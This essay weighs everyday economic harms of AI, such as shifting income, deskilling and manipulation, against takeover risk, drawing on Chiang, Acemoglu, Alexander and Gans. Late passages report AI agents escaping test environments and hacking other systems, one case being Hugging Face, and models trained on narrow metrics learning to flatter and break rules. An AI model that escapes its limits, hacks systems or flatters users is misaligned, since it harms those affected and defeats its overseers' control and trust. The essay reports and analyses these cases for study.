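# Everyday Harms of AI in the Service of Concentrated Wealth: Lost Skills, Lost Motivation and Manipulation

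## What the argument claims, and the terms it uses

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) chiefly fear takeover, meaning that AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's wishes. A small-scale example would be a company whose AI runs the payroll, the servers and the door locks, and whose staff can no longer switch it off. Other critics think the nearer danger is the firms that own the technology. They expect AI to enrich those firms at the expense of workers and customers, wear down skills and the will to work, and make the public easier to manipulate. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has made a version of this case, and so has the economist Daron Acemoglu, in *Harms of AI* (2021).

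By late 2026 AI was very widely used. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and CTV News had earlier reported the company's count of more than two million businesses. US surveys give different levels of use, presumably because their questions and samples differ, but they all show it rising. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) gave the Pew Research Center's figure for chatbot use as 49%, up from 33% two years before. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* (Edelman, 2026) reported that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March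 2026 to 19% in August.

### The five steps

Set out premise by premise, the argument runs as follows.

1. Firms seeking profit build and deploy most AI.
2. AI in their hands moves income from workers and customers to owners.
3. It weakens workers' skills and motivation.
4. It makes people easier to steer, as buyers and as voters.
5. These harms are already under way or close, so they deserve attention before takeover does.

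Each step can be true or false on its own. Competition might force profit-seeking firms to pass most of their savings on to customers, so little income would move to owners. A charity's free tool could make nobody richer and still leave its users unable to write a letter without it. A government could use AI to manipulate its citizens without any company's involvement. Good evidence for one step is therefore weak evidence for the rest, and refuting one does not refute the others.

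The steps support one another, which accounts for much of the argument's appeal. Firms seeking profit have a reason to want cheap labor and customers who are easy to influence. Workers with less skill are easier to replace and have less bargaining power, so losing skills can lower their pay.

The fifth step ranks dangers as well as describing them, but a "more immediate" danger is not necessarily a larger one. A homeowner might have a leaking roof that will cost $2,000 this winter and a 1% chance of a fire that would cost $400,000. The leak is more immediate, but the expected loss from fire is $4,000, twice as much. If the chance of fire is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $400, and the leak is the larger danger. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Scott Alexander made this point against one of Acemoglu's columns, observing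 that hurricanes and wildfires today are no reason to stop worrying about a climate famine in 2100.

A critic who puts everyday harms first therefore has to add a premise. The premise might be that AI takeover is very unlikely, or that today's harms will be hard to undo if nobody addresses them. Acemoglu raised the second concern in 2021, though he granted that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms were imminent or substantial.

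### Income and the Luddites

Economists track how income is divided with the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Suppose a bakery has $100 a day left after buying flour and fuel, and pays its bakers $60 of that. Its labor share is 60%. The owner then installs a machine, and the daily sum rises to $200 and the bakers' pay to $80. The labor share has fallen to 40%, but the bakers earn $20 a day more. The claim about income therefore has a weak version, in which workers get a smaller share of a larger total, and a strong version, in which their pay falls. A falling labor share supports the weak version but doesn't show that pay has fallen.

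In economics, rent is income above what it would take to keep a worker or firm in its present activity. A taxi driver who would stay in the job for $20 an hour, but earns $30 because the city limits the number of licenses, collects $10 an hour in rent. A firm with no serious rivals can also collect rent, by charging more than it needs to stay in business. AI could therefore enrich owners by leaving their firm without serious rivals, or by letting beginners do a job that used to command a premium.

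Disputes over machines and wages are much older than computers. The Luddites were English textile workers, many with years of training in their craft. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* traces their revolt to Nottinghamshire in 1811, where employers were using new machines to replace skilled workers and cut pay. It spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year. The Luddites petitioned, held public protests and wrote to officials and industrialists, as well as smashing the knitting frames and looms they are remembered for. The government sent troops and made machine breaking a capital crime, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

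According to a historian interviewed by Christopher Klein, the Luddites objected to employers who used existing machines to cut wages and make shoddy clothing, not to new kinds of machine. "Luddite" now means someone who dislikes technology, which misstates their complaint. Acemoglu makes the same distinction for AI when he writes that the harms are not inherent in the technology.

The Luddites were partly right about their prospects. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky, in *How to Prevent an AI Apocalypse* (2023), notes that 250,000 handloom jobs disappeared between 1820 and 1860, while Britain's population and real income per head multiplied. The lost jobs illustrate the displacement effect, the fall in demand for labor when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect works against it, raising demand for labor when automation cuts costs and output grows. Average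 income can rise for forty years while a particular weaver never recovers what he lost, and Skidelsky quotes David Ricardo, a leading economist of the period, agreeing with the laborers that machinery was often against their interests. Horses fared worse than people, since engines replaced them and their numbers fell. The weavers' case is reassuring only as long as there is other work that people do better or more cheaply than machines.

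### Skill, motivation and the planning of work

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had, because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. An example is a cab driver who can no longer cross town without a navigation app after following one for ten years. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the practice tasks, as when the driver's daughter learns to drive with the app running and never learns the streets. Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, credits the distinction to Abdulnour and colleagues, who were writing about medical education. Deskilling should show up when experienced people try to work without the machine, and practice may bring the skill back. Never-skilling may go unnoticed until the experienced people retire.

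Either loss can go unnoticed for a long time. Belshaw cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which explains that automating routine work leaves people to handle the rare, hard cases without the practice that used to prepare them. Pilots who rely on autopilot are the standard example.

The classic explanation of why an employer would want less skilled workers comes from the American political economist Harry Braverman. His *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) examines the methods of Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management". Machinists in Taylor's day relied on judgment to turn metal on a lathe. Taylor counted twelve variables in that operation, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool, the depth of the cut and the speed. Starting in 1880, he ran experiments for 26 years, cut up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel,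 and reduced the results to a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step. After that, his machinists had to follow instructions.

Braverman saw a general procedure in this. Managers collect the knowledge that workers carry in their heads. They move the thinking to a planning department, which Braverman called the "separation of conception from execution". Then they give each worker a task, planned at least a day ahead, that sets the method and the time allowed. Management gets cheaper labor and control over the pace of work. Taylor wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when men of "smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines. Workers kept little of the gain. Taylor got a laborer he called Schmidt to load 47½ tons of pig iron a day for about $1.85, when the going rate had been $1.15. According to Braverman, employers cut such premiums as soon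 as labor market conditions allowed.

Braverman was describing jobs more than people. The older machinists presumably kept their knowledge for years, but employers stopped needing it, so the next generation had little reason to acquire it. This is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. Critics also disputed how completely managers got their way. The historian David Noble thought Braverman too pessimistic and documented workers who resisted management on the shop floor.

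AI developers similarly draw on workers' knowledge when they train language models on text and code that skilled people wrote. Taylor needed 26 years for one trade, whereas a single model draws on a great many. In Braverman's account, planning moved from workers to managers. But the AI agents that OpenAI introduced in September 2026 can take on ongoing responsibilities, so AI may now do some of the planning, and managers' skills are at risk too.

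Belshaw takes Braverman's real question to be who gets to decide. Someone who gives up long division for a calculator has chosen to, unlike an employee whose managers automate part of her job without her consent. This test is useful, but it leaves out wages, which were half of Braverman's complaint. It also works badly for some AI use, such as when an employee takes up a chatbot unprompted because her colleagues already work faster with one. The test treats this as her choice, even though the pressure to keep up made it less than fully free.

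Motivation is separate from skill. A translator who spends her days correcting machine drafts might still translate as well as ever but no longer care to. Intrinsic motivation is the willingness to do a task because it is interesting in itself, apart from pay or pressure. An accountant who bakes bread on Sundays because she enjoys it is intrinsically motivated. Persistence, a related quality, means continuing to work at a hard problem when one could give up without penalty, as a crossword solver does when she stays with the last clue although the answers are on the back page.

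### Persuasion, manipulation and the market in predictions

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. A neighbor who talks a man into seeing a dentist has persuaded him. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its purpose or exploiting a weakness the person does not see. A shopping app manipulates a customer if it detects that she buys on impulse late at night and times its discounts for midnight. Much persuasion is honest, so an experiment in which a chatbot changes people's minds is not evidence of manipulation until someone examines how the chatbot changed them.

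The critics' account of why firms would manipulate people draws most on Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School and author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. She summarized the book in a Harvard Gazette interview, *High tech is watching you* (2019). By her account, Google found that it was collecting more data on its users' behavior than it needed to run its services. It used the surplus to compute "prediction products", estimates of what people would do next, and sold them to advertisers. Other industries followed, from insurance to cars. Competition then pushed firms to make their predictions more reliable, which they found meant influencing the behavior itself, with subtle cues, rewards and punishments that steer people toward whatever is most profitable for the firms.

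Zuboff adds that the firms hid all this from the start because they knew users were unlikely to agree to it. If she is right, the practice fits the definition of manipulation. She also denies that the practice was inevitable, and finds it easy to imagine digital technology without this way of making money. Her account is stronger on the firms' motives than on their results, since a firm may try hard to steer its customers and mostly fail. Her remark that the companies "know everything about us" is also an exaggeration.

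The systems she described in 2019 worked from the traces people left online. People now talk with chatbots, and often tell them outright what they want and what troubles them. A firm that wanted to predict or steer its users would now have better information and a more direct way to influence them, and to that extent her argument is stronger now.

### Trials and observational studies

Several of the five steps are claims about cause and effect, and the relevant studies mostly use two designs. A randomized trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the condition. An observational study compares groups or periods without random assignment, so other causes may explain the difference.

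Belshaw describes an example of each. Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school math students in Turkey, randomly assigning them to practice with or without GPT-4, a language model. With that many students, random assignment should make the groups similar in other ways, such as how hard the students work. Students who had unrestricted access did worse in exams without it than students who had never had it, so the access was the likely cause. Budzyń and colleagues followed doctors in Poland who were already using AI to help them spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn cancerous. After the doctors had grown used to the help, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is a fall of six percentage points (the difference between the two percentages), or about a fifth in relative terms. Deskilling would explain the fall, but so might a change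 in the patients or a heavier workload. The study could not rule those out because it did not randomly assign doctors or patients.

Trials are also limited because most are short and test a narrow task. They are practical for studying skill, effort and persuasion, but economists can't assign whole economies to go without AI. To study the labor share, they have to rely on observational data and on what happened after earlier machines were introduced.

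## The case that everyday harms come first

Chiang and Acemoglu made the two best-known versions of this case. Chiang argued from an analogy with management consultants, and Acemoglu mostly from economic theory and the history of earlier machines. Neither argument rests on trials. Both think the people who pay for AI decide what it does to everyone else, but they disagree about why those people would choose harmful uses, and so about what would change their minds.

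### AI as a management consultancy

Chiang's essay "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?" appeared in the New Yorker in May 2023. McKinsey is a consultancy that large companies hire for advice, including on where to cut jobs. Chiang proposed thinking of AI in the same way, as something companies buy to lower their costs. He asked how to keep the technology from working as "capital's willing executioners", in a passage that the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023).

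Consultants also take the blame. Executives who want to close a plant can say that outside experts recommended it. Chiang thought companies were already using "the algorithm" as the same kind of excuse, even though they had commissioned it themselves. A bank manager can tell an applicant that the system scored her too low, without mentioning that the bank chose the passing score.

In the most original part of the essay, Chiang imagined an AI that does what people tell it and keeps checking that it has understood, which he called the dream of many AI researchers. He thought it could still cause as much harm as McKinsey has. Suppose a supermarket chain asks such a system to lower its wage bill by 10%. The system asks whether overtime counts, gets an answer, and draws up a schedule that splits full-time jobs into part-time ones without benefits. It has followed its instructions correctly. Research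 that keeps AI systems faithful to their owners' instructions might help to prevent an AI takeover, but it wouldn't protect the supermarket's workers from losing their full-time jobs and benefits.

One response is to build a kinder AI that refuses to suggest such things. Chiang compared this to fighting McKinsey by founding a consultancy that gives only socially responsible advice. He argued that the biggest companies would keep hiring McKinsey because its advice raises shareholder value more, and that most would choose their AI on the same basis. This argument doesn't require developers to be greedy, because if nine laboratories build the kinder AI and a tenth doesn't, the customers will go to the tenth.

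Chiang's argument assumes that considerate AI is less profitable for the buyer, and Chiang did not try to show how often that is true. A chain that loses its experienced cashiers may lose shoppers too. The argument also assumes that inconsiderate AI is legal. A minimum wage binds all employers, considerate or not, and a rule about AI could do the same. The argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on developers' good intentions, but a weak objection to regulation, which Chiang was not opposing.

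Chiang's broader criticism is of capitalism. On Ezra Klein's podcast, as Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he said that fears about technology are mostly fears about how capitalism will use it. He told Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, in *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art*, that capitalism aims to turn the whole world into a widget factory and that AI is a powerful tool for doing so. In his New Yorker essay, quoted in the blog post *Artificial Intelligence McKinsey*, he wrote that everyone should strive to be a Luddite, meaning that people should care more about economic justice than about the private accumulation of capital.

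Chiang also doubted that AI would become extremely powerful. In an earlier New Yorker essay, which Olsen describes, he argued against the idea that AI programs would design better and better versions of themselves. The comparison with McKinsey doesn't depend on that doubt. A more capable AI is a more effective consultant and can replace more kinds of workers, so progress since 2023 makes the harm he described larger. But progress also weakens his grounds for thinking that takeover is remote, and he needs that claim to argue that everyday harms come first.

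### Acemoglu's three groups of harms

In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu sorted the dangers into three groups:

- **Control of information.** Firms that hold detailed data on their customers can use it to manipulate them, charge them more and shut out competitors.
- **Labor.** Employers can automate too much, monitor workers more closely and leave people with less practice in exercising judgment.
- **Political communication.** Platforms can spread misleading or divisive material, and governments can use similar tools to watch their citizens.

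In slides for a talk, Acemoglu (2021) called AI an unusually centralized technology and said that a technology's effects often depend on whose vision and interests shape it.

Two claims connect the groups. The first is Acemoglu's view that the harms come from choices about which kinds of AI to build. A firm can use AI to take over a task or to let a worker do something new. For example, an electrician could use a tool that draws on thousands of similar faults to diagnose a rare one he otherwise couldn't. Acemoglu's *Written Testimony* (2023) to a US Senate committee describes how Henry Ford's factories automated a good deal of craft work but also needed many people for design, planning, inspection and quality control. Acemoglu attributes much of the broad wage growth of the 1950s and 1960s to new tasks like these.

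A comparison between countries supports him. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers created many new tasks by redesigning jobs when they brought in robots, and that American companies did not. If similar machines had different effects on workers, the machines alone can't explain the outcome.

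Acemoglu is less sure why computers have mostly automated work since the 1980s. He told the senators that computers might be better suited to automation, but he thought it more likely that firms had neglected the alternatives. One of his reasons was that computers have produced disappointing productivity gains, which he took as a sign of too much automation. Slow reorganization could also explain those disappointing gains. The economist Joshua Gans notes in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* that electricity took decades to raise productivity much, because firms had to change whole systems to benefit from it.

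There is also a puzzle in Acemoglu's position that Chiang's avoids. In Acemoglu's *Not All Is Well with AI* (2026), a set of slides for the World Bank, he predicts bigger productivity gains from AI that helps workers take on new tasks than from AI that replaces them. Firms seeking profit ought to want those gains. He gives several reasons why they might not pursue them:

- US taxes take 25–30% when a firm hires labor and only about 5% when it buys equipment or computers.
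- Technology companies make their money by selling software to large businesses, which suits automation, and they know little about what a nurse or an electrician does.
- AI researchers since Alan Turing have wanted to build machines that equal people, and have given less thought to machines that help them.

Chiang thinks harmful AI prevails because it is profitable, while Acemoglu thinks taxes, habits and ambitions lead firms away from kinds of AI that would often be more productive. If Acemoglu is right, redirecting AI might cost fairly little, and some companies would gain from it. If Chiang is right, shareholders would have to accept lower returns.

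### Whether competition helps

Acemoglu's second general claim is that more competition, which economists usually expect to protect customers, may not cure the harms and could make some of them worse. Suppose one of two video apps funded by advertising starts showing clips that make people angry, and its users stay 10% longer. Advertisers move their money there, and the rival has to copy the change or shrink. A third app would face the same pressure. Competition can affect jobs in the same way, and Acemoglu told the Senate that competitive pressure was one reason many US corporations concentrated on cutting costs.

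His 2021 slides refer to the "futility" of relying on competition or further innovation to solve these problems. He has since become more favorable to competition. In 2023 he thought a market with many small AI providers would be no panacea but would at least prevent monopoly. The World Bank slides go a little further and suggest that more competition could have produced more tools that help workers. These statements are compatible, because competition can keep prices down and still reward whatever holds people's attention. But their emphasis is quite different, and "futility" now looks too strong.

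Cowen challenged the idea that AI concentrates power. He argued that many American companies use free models, often Chinese, which by some claims are only nine months behind the best. He expected the gains to go to users, as they did with electricity. Acemoglu replied that he goes back and forth on this. He put the chance that the companies building the big models will not capture most of the profit at about 30%, a number he admitted was made up. In that case, much of the profit might still go to chip makers such as Nvidia. Acemoglu is the best-known academic proponent of the claim that AI will enrich a few developers, but he holds it without much confidence.

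He was just as open in 2021 that his arguments in *Harms of AI* were theoretical and that there was too little data to settle them. He thought this made it more valuable to work out the consequences before they became difficult to reverse. That is reasonable, but the same argument applies to AI takeover, which might also be irreversible, so anyone who accepts it can't dismiss takeover because the evidence is thin.

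### Persuasion as a source of power

If the harms come from choices, it matters who makes them. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson argue that powerful people in modern societies rely heavily on persuading others that a plan that suits the powerful is good for everyone. One of their examples is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the Frenchman who promoted the Suez Canal. His success there gave him such prestige that investors backed his next plan, a sea-level canal through Panama, despite the mountains and tropical disease. More than 20,000 people died, and the company failed. Another example is the Wall Street bankers who persuaded officials during the 2008 crisis that rescuing the banks on generous terms was the only way to save the economy.

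Lesseps seems to have believed in his canal, and he promoted it openly, which is different from timing a shopping app's discounts for a customer's weak moments. The danger was that people deferred to him because he had been right before. Leaders of AI companies have a similar advantage because they have built something many experts did not expect to work, so their views on jobs or education may get more respect than they deserve.

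Chiang similarly complained that people confuse technology with capitalism and capitalism with progress. This confusion makes a critic of layoffs sound like an opponent of progress. Research can reinforce it if most of the work takes place inside the companies. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, cited in the World Bank slides, industry alone accounts for 57% of AI research and universities alone for 12%. University researchers can study AI for electricians without asking whether it will sell, though they may lack the money and computing power to build it.

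Control over information doesn't always favor the powerful. Acemoglu told the senators that the printing press broke the hold of kings and clergy over what people could read, and that Napoleon later used it to build loyalty to the state. He added that officials in Taiwan have used AI tools extensively to make government more transparent and gather citizens' views on policy.

### How the harms reinforce one another

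Critics who hold all of these views describe something like a loop. Automation and deskilling weaken workers' bargaining power, so owners keep more of the income. Owners spend part of it on lobbying, research and media, which helps keep taxes and rules favorable to them. Platforms that can steer the public make organized opposition less likely, and the next generation of technology then suits the owners as well.

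The evidence is much stronger for some links in this loop than for others. Most of the evidence below comes from Acemoglu's testimony, and almost all of it concerns technologies older than today's AI.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Automation lowers the pay of the workers it replaces | Wages and employment fell more in US regions that adopted industrial robots faster | Shown for robots, in observational studies |
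| Workers with less skill bargain worse | Histories of particular trades and interviews with workers | Argued |
| Lost work makes politics more extreme | Polarization rose more where robots or Chinese imports had cost jobs | Shown for robots and imports, in observational studies |
| Richer firms gain influence over policy and research | A few firms hold much of the wealth and do much of the research | Argued; the firms have the means |
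| AI makes platforms better at manipulation | Studies of social media, before chatbots were common | Argued; "not conclusive", by Acemoglu's own account in 2023 |
| Workers and citizens with less power withdraw from public life | Very little, as Acemoglu acknowledged | Argued |

The link from automation to pay is the best supported part of the loop because, unlike most of the rest, it is based on data about actual wages. Acemoglu attributes more than half of the rise in US wage inequality since 1980 to automation, and perhaps as much as three quarters. These estimates come from his own research, and other economists dispute how much automation harms workers overall.

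Few people test whether losing skills weakens workers' bargaining power, because the link sounds obvious. A robot that replaces a welder lowers his pay without making him worse at welding, so studies of robots provide little evidence about deskilling. To show the link, researchers would have to follow workers who lost a skill but kept their jobs, and see whether their pay fell behind. Acemoglu cited no study of this kind. The journalist Brian Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. The summary of his conversation with Jon Bateman, *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), describes bosses using new technology as leverage to deskill and destabilize workers. His interviews can show how this happens but not how common it is, because he was looking for people whom AI had affected. If Merchant is right about leverage, employers may not need the AI to work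 well. An illustrator who fears that a program will replace her may accept a lower rate even if the program draws badly.

The evidence that money buys influence is also incomplete. According to the World Bank slides, seven companies make up 60% of the value of the NASDAQ stock exchange. That figure indicates how much they could spend on influence, but not what they gained from any spending. The low tax on equipment is what one would expect if business had shaped the law, but most of the tax code predates AI companies, so they can hardly be responsible for it.

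A chain of claims is less certain than any single claim in it. If four independent claims each have a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 24%. This is a reason to doubt the loop as a whole, but much less of a reason to doubt the separate harms, because each can occur without the others.

History also suggests that people can break the loop. Acemoglu told the Senate that the first hundred years of the Industrial Revolution were awful for the British working class, with stagnant incomes, longer hours and worse health. Factory owners had the wealth, and only the very privileged could take part in politics. Yet over the following decades Parliament legalized trade unions, abolished the laws that made it hard for workers to quit, and gradually extended the vote to all adults. Acemoglu uses this history to show that progress for workers was not automatic, but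 it is equally good evidence that the wealthy do not always keep their political power. Nineteenth-century workers, though, had power because their employers needed them and they could strike. AI that could do most jobs would take much of that power away.

### Acemoglu's position in 2026

Acemoglu has changed some of his views as AI has improved. In 2023 he told the Senate that he did not think artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that match people at all mental tasks, was feasible within the next several decades. In an August 2026 interview with Lichtenberg, *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (2026), he criticized enthusiasts who can't bear any challenge to the idea that AI will be good for everybody. He also criticized people, some of them on the left, who call the models "stochastic parrots", systems that string together plausible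 words without understanding them. He said that anyone who uses the models can see this is wrong, and he praised the models' work on mathematical proofs. He was still "very worried" about what would happen without a change of direction.

He remains more cautious than most about the economic gains. He had estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital, by roughly 0.55% in total over ten years. In July he told Cowen that he would now raise his estimates somewhat, but not radically, because businesses had been slow to adopt the technology. Low gains would be worse for workers in one respect. If AI replaces workers but saves firms little money, there is little productivity effect to offset the displacement effect. Much more capable AI would strengthen both effects, and we can't tell from theory alone which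 would be larger.

He also rejects the way Chiang frames the problem. In June he told Lichtenberg, in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (2026), that he dislikes the word "capitalism" because it lumps together economies as different as Sweden's and Egypt's. He would rather talk about corporate power, monopoly, and AI's effects on jobs and inequality. Acemoglu expects institutions to make a large difference to the harms AI causes, but if capitalism as such were the problem, Sweden and the United States should expect much the same harms.

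Acemoglu's ranking of the dangers has changed the most. In a newspaper column that MIT News excerpts, he worried more about AI undermining people's ability to learn, share knowledge and find meaning in what they do than about superintelligent machines ruling over them. Then OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, while pursuing goals they had been given. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (October 2026), Acemoglu still asked whose objectives AI serves and noted that the interests of AI leaders differ from those of American workers, but he called preventing rogue superintelligent AI the "more urgent challenge". He also saw no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better.

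That article attributes both flattery and hacking to companies training models to score well on narrow measures, such as user approval, engagement and the number of tasks completed. A model trained for approval learns to flatter, and one trained to finish tasks may learn to break rules when the task is otherwise impossible. Acemoglu calls the result "distorted intelligence" and thinks this term describes the problem better than "superintelligence" does. Gans (2026) replied in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* that a system can be both distorted and superintelligent, and that AI safety researchers have traditionally feared this combination.

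## Two opposing cases: takeover comes first, or the gains will spread

Some of Acemoglu's critics accept that everyday harms matter but think takeover is the larger danger. Others, many of them economists, think he exaggerates those harms, because the gains from earlier machines eventually reached most people.

### Alexander's reply to Acemoglu

Acemoglu (2021), in the Washington Post article *The AI we should fear is already here*, argued that people should fear AI for what it was already doing. Employers were using it to cut jobs and watch their workers, American courts were using it in bail decisions, and it was warping debate on social media. He urged readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people.

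Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that the column listed present harms and then dismissed a future one without arguing against it. By the same reasoning, an economist could point to yesterday's 0.5% fall in the Dow and tell people to stop worrying about a future collapse. This was slightly unfair, because Acemoglu had also written that AI was nowhere near true reasoning, which would be a reason to think superintelligence was a long way off. But that reason depended on the AI of 2021, and he had given it up by the time he spoke to Lichtenberg in August 2026.

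Alexander also denied that people have to choose between the two worries. Researchers from both sides had met at the Asilomar conference and drawn up a joint agenda, and some of their work overlaps. For example, a tool that reveals how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions might later reveal whether a much more capable system is hiding its real goals. But such a tool would not help the workers in Chiang's argument, because their employer's AI does exactly what the employer asks.

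Most importantly, he argued that takeover is a different kind of danger from most complaints about AI, which apply to any powerful technology. Electricity put lamplighters out of work, carried propaganda by radio and television, and probably runs through the fences of Chinese prison camps. In each case people used a tool to do harm more efficiently. Superintelligent AI would be a new class of actor, with ethics that people only partly control. Societies have long used police, courts and elections to deal with people who misuse tools, but they have almost no experience with tools that pursue their own aims.

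Alexander also doubted the evidence for the everyday harms. Acemoglu had cited his own research as finding that firms that increase their use of AI by 1% cut their hiring by about 1%. The underlying paper found that workplaces exposed to AI were hiring fewer people for non-AI jobs, but it found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. Alexander concluded that this was at most a very faint signal, though he expected AI to cause unemployment fairly soon. His reading was fair in 2021, and it weakened Acemoglu's column, which mainly claimed that present harms deserve priority because people can already see them.

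Alexander rebutted a bad reason for ignoring takeover, and he noted that Stephen Hawking and the AI researcher Stuart Russell were worried about it. Their concern is a good reason to investigate the risk, but none of this establishes how likely takeover is.

### Scale and irreversibility

The case for putting takeover first depends on how much people would lose and for how long. Suppose, for illustration, that everyday harms cost a country 2% of its income every year and take 30 years to bring under control, for a total of 60% of one year's income. Suppose also that a takeover would cost the country everything it would otherwise have earned over the next century, or 100 years' income. Takeover is then the larger expected loss if its probability is above 0.6%. At 1%, the expected loss from takeover is a full year's income, while at 0.5% it is half a year's income, which is less than the loss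 from everyday harms.

The example assumes that people can fix everyday harms. A city that finds lead in its water pipes can replace the pipes, and most safety rules began after somebody noticed an injury. Nobody could make such corrections after a takeover, since by definition AI systems would have lasting control, so people who fear takeover want precautions before there is proof.

But everyday harms might last too, as Acemoglu warned in *Harms of AI*. If the 2% loss continued for the whole century, it would add up to two years' income, and the chance of takeover would have to be above 2% to outweigh it. Someone who expects a permanent loss of skills or democratic control can therefore accept this arithmetic and still put everyday harms first.

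Expected losses also aren't enough to decide where to spend money. Suppose, in the original example, that $1 billion could either cut the everyday harms by a tenth or lower the chance of takeover from 1% to 0.99%. The first would save 6% of a year's income and the second only 1%. The takeover camp therefore has to show both that the problem is large and that work on it makes a difference.

A more general objection is that a big enough imagined loss can outweigh anything, however improbable it is. This would be a serious problem if the chance of takeover were one in a billion, but those who put takeover first think it is far higher. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want them to), thinks a takeover could happen within six to twelve months. Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment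 and security are much better. Mowshowitz also notes that many people are skeptical.

### Forecasts and incidents in 2026

In 2021 Alexander was mostly asking people to take a distant possibility seriously, but by November 2026 some forecasters were giving dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their group, the AI Futures Project, is best known for a scenario called *AI 2027*.

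Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on evidence from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November at less than 4%. They then projected several trends forward. The simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, while one version of their full model, adjusted to match the new estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

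The date matters because AI that can do AI research could help design its own successor, which could design a better one, and so on, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. If it happens quickly, people will have little time to notice that a system has the wrong aims. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, but that judgment is separate from the forecast. Someone could expect such a system in 2027 and still think its developers will keep control of it.

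Evidence about control has changed too. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents escaping test environments and hacking other systems. None of them was a takeover, which would have to last. But companies now report that their own agents have acted outside the limits set for them, which was mostly a prediction when Acemoglu wrote his column.

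Critics who put everyday harms first can reply that the forecasts are too uncertain to set priorities by. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. The sharp revision came in November and relied heavily on METR's estimate of the pace of progress at a single company. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. At 1.3, AI would be adding only about a quarter to the speed of progress. By contrast, researchers can measure wages and exam scores this year, and governments can check whether a remedy has worked.

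This is a good reply to anyone who treats 2027 as a settled date, but a weaker reason to assume that takeover is far away, because uncertain forecasts can also be too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Separately, a harm that is easy to measure is not necessarily large.

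Acemoglu takes rogue AI seriously but doubts that superintelligence is the problem. In an article that Gans quotes, Acemoglu suspected that developers were building "a brittle house of cards", more likely to malfunction the more people demand of it. IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) describes another of his papers, in which he calls for shifting the discussion from speculative fears about general AI toward policies that help workers.

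### Gans's critique of Acemoglu and Johnson

Joshua Gans agrees with *Power and Progress* about power but disagrees with it about AI. Acemoglu and Johnson expect a lot of "so-so automation", in which a machine replaces people without doing the job much better, as with a self-checkout kiosk that works badly. Workers are then displaced, with little productivity gain to offset the displacement. Gans argues that this prediction depends on two assumptions, and he rejects both.

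Gans disputed one assumption, that AI won't raise productivity much. He pointed out that a coding assistant had already made programmers as much as 50% more productive, and that AI was reducing errors in many medical tasks. He also thought so-so automation would be rare, since a firm has to reorganize itself to use AI well and won't take the trouble for a small gain.

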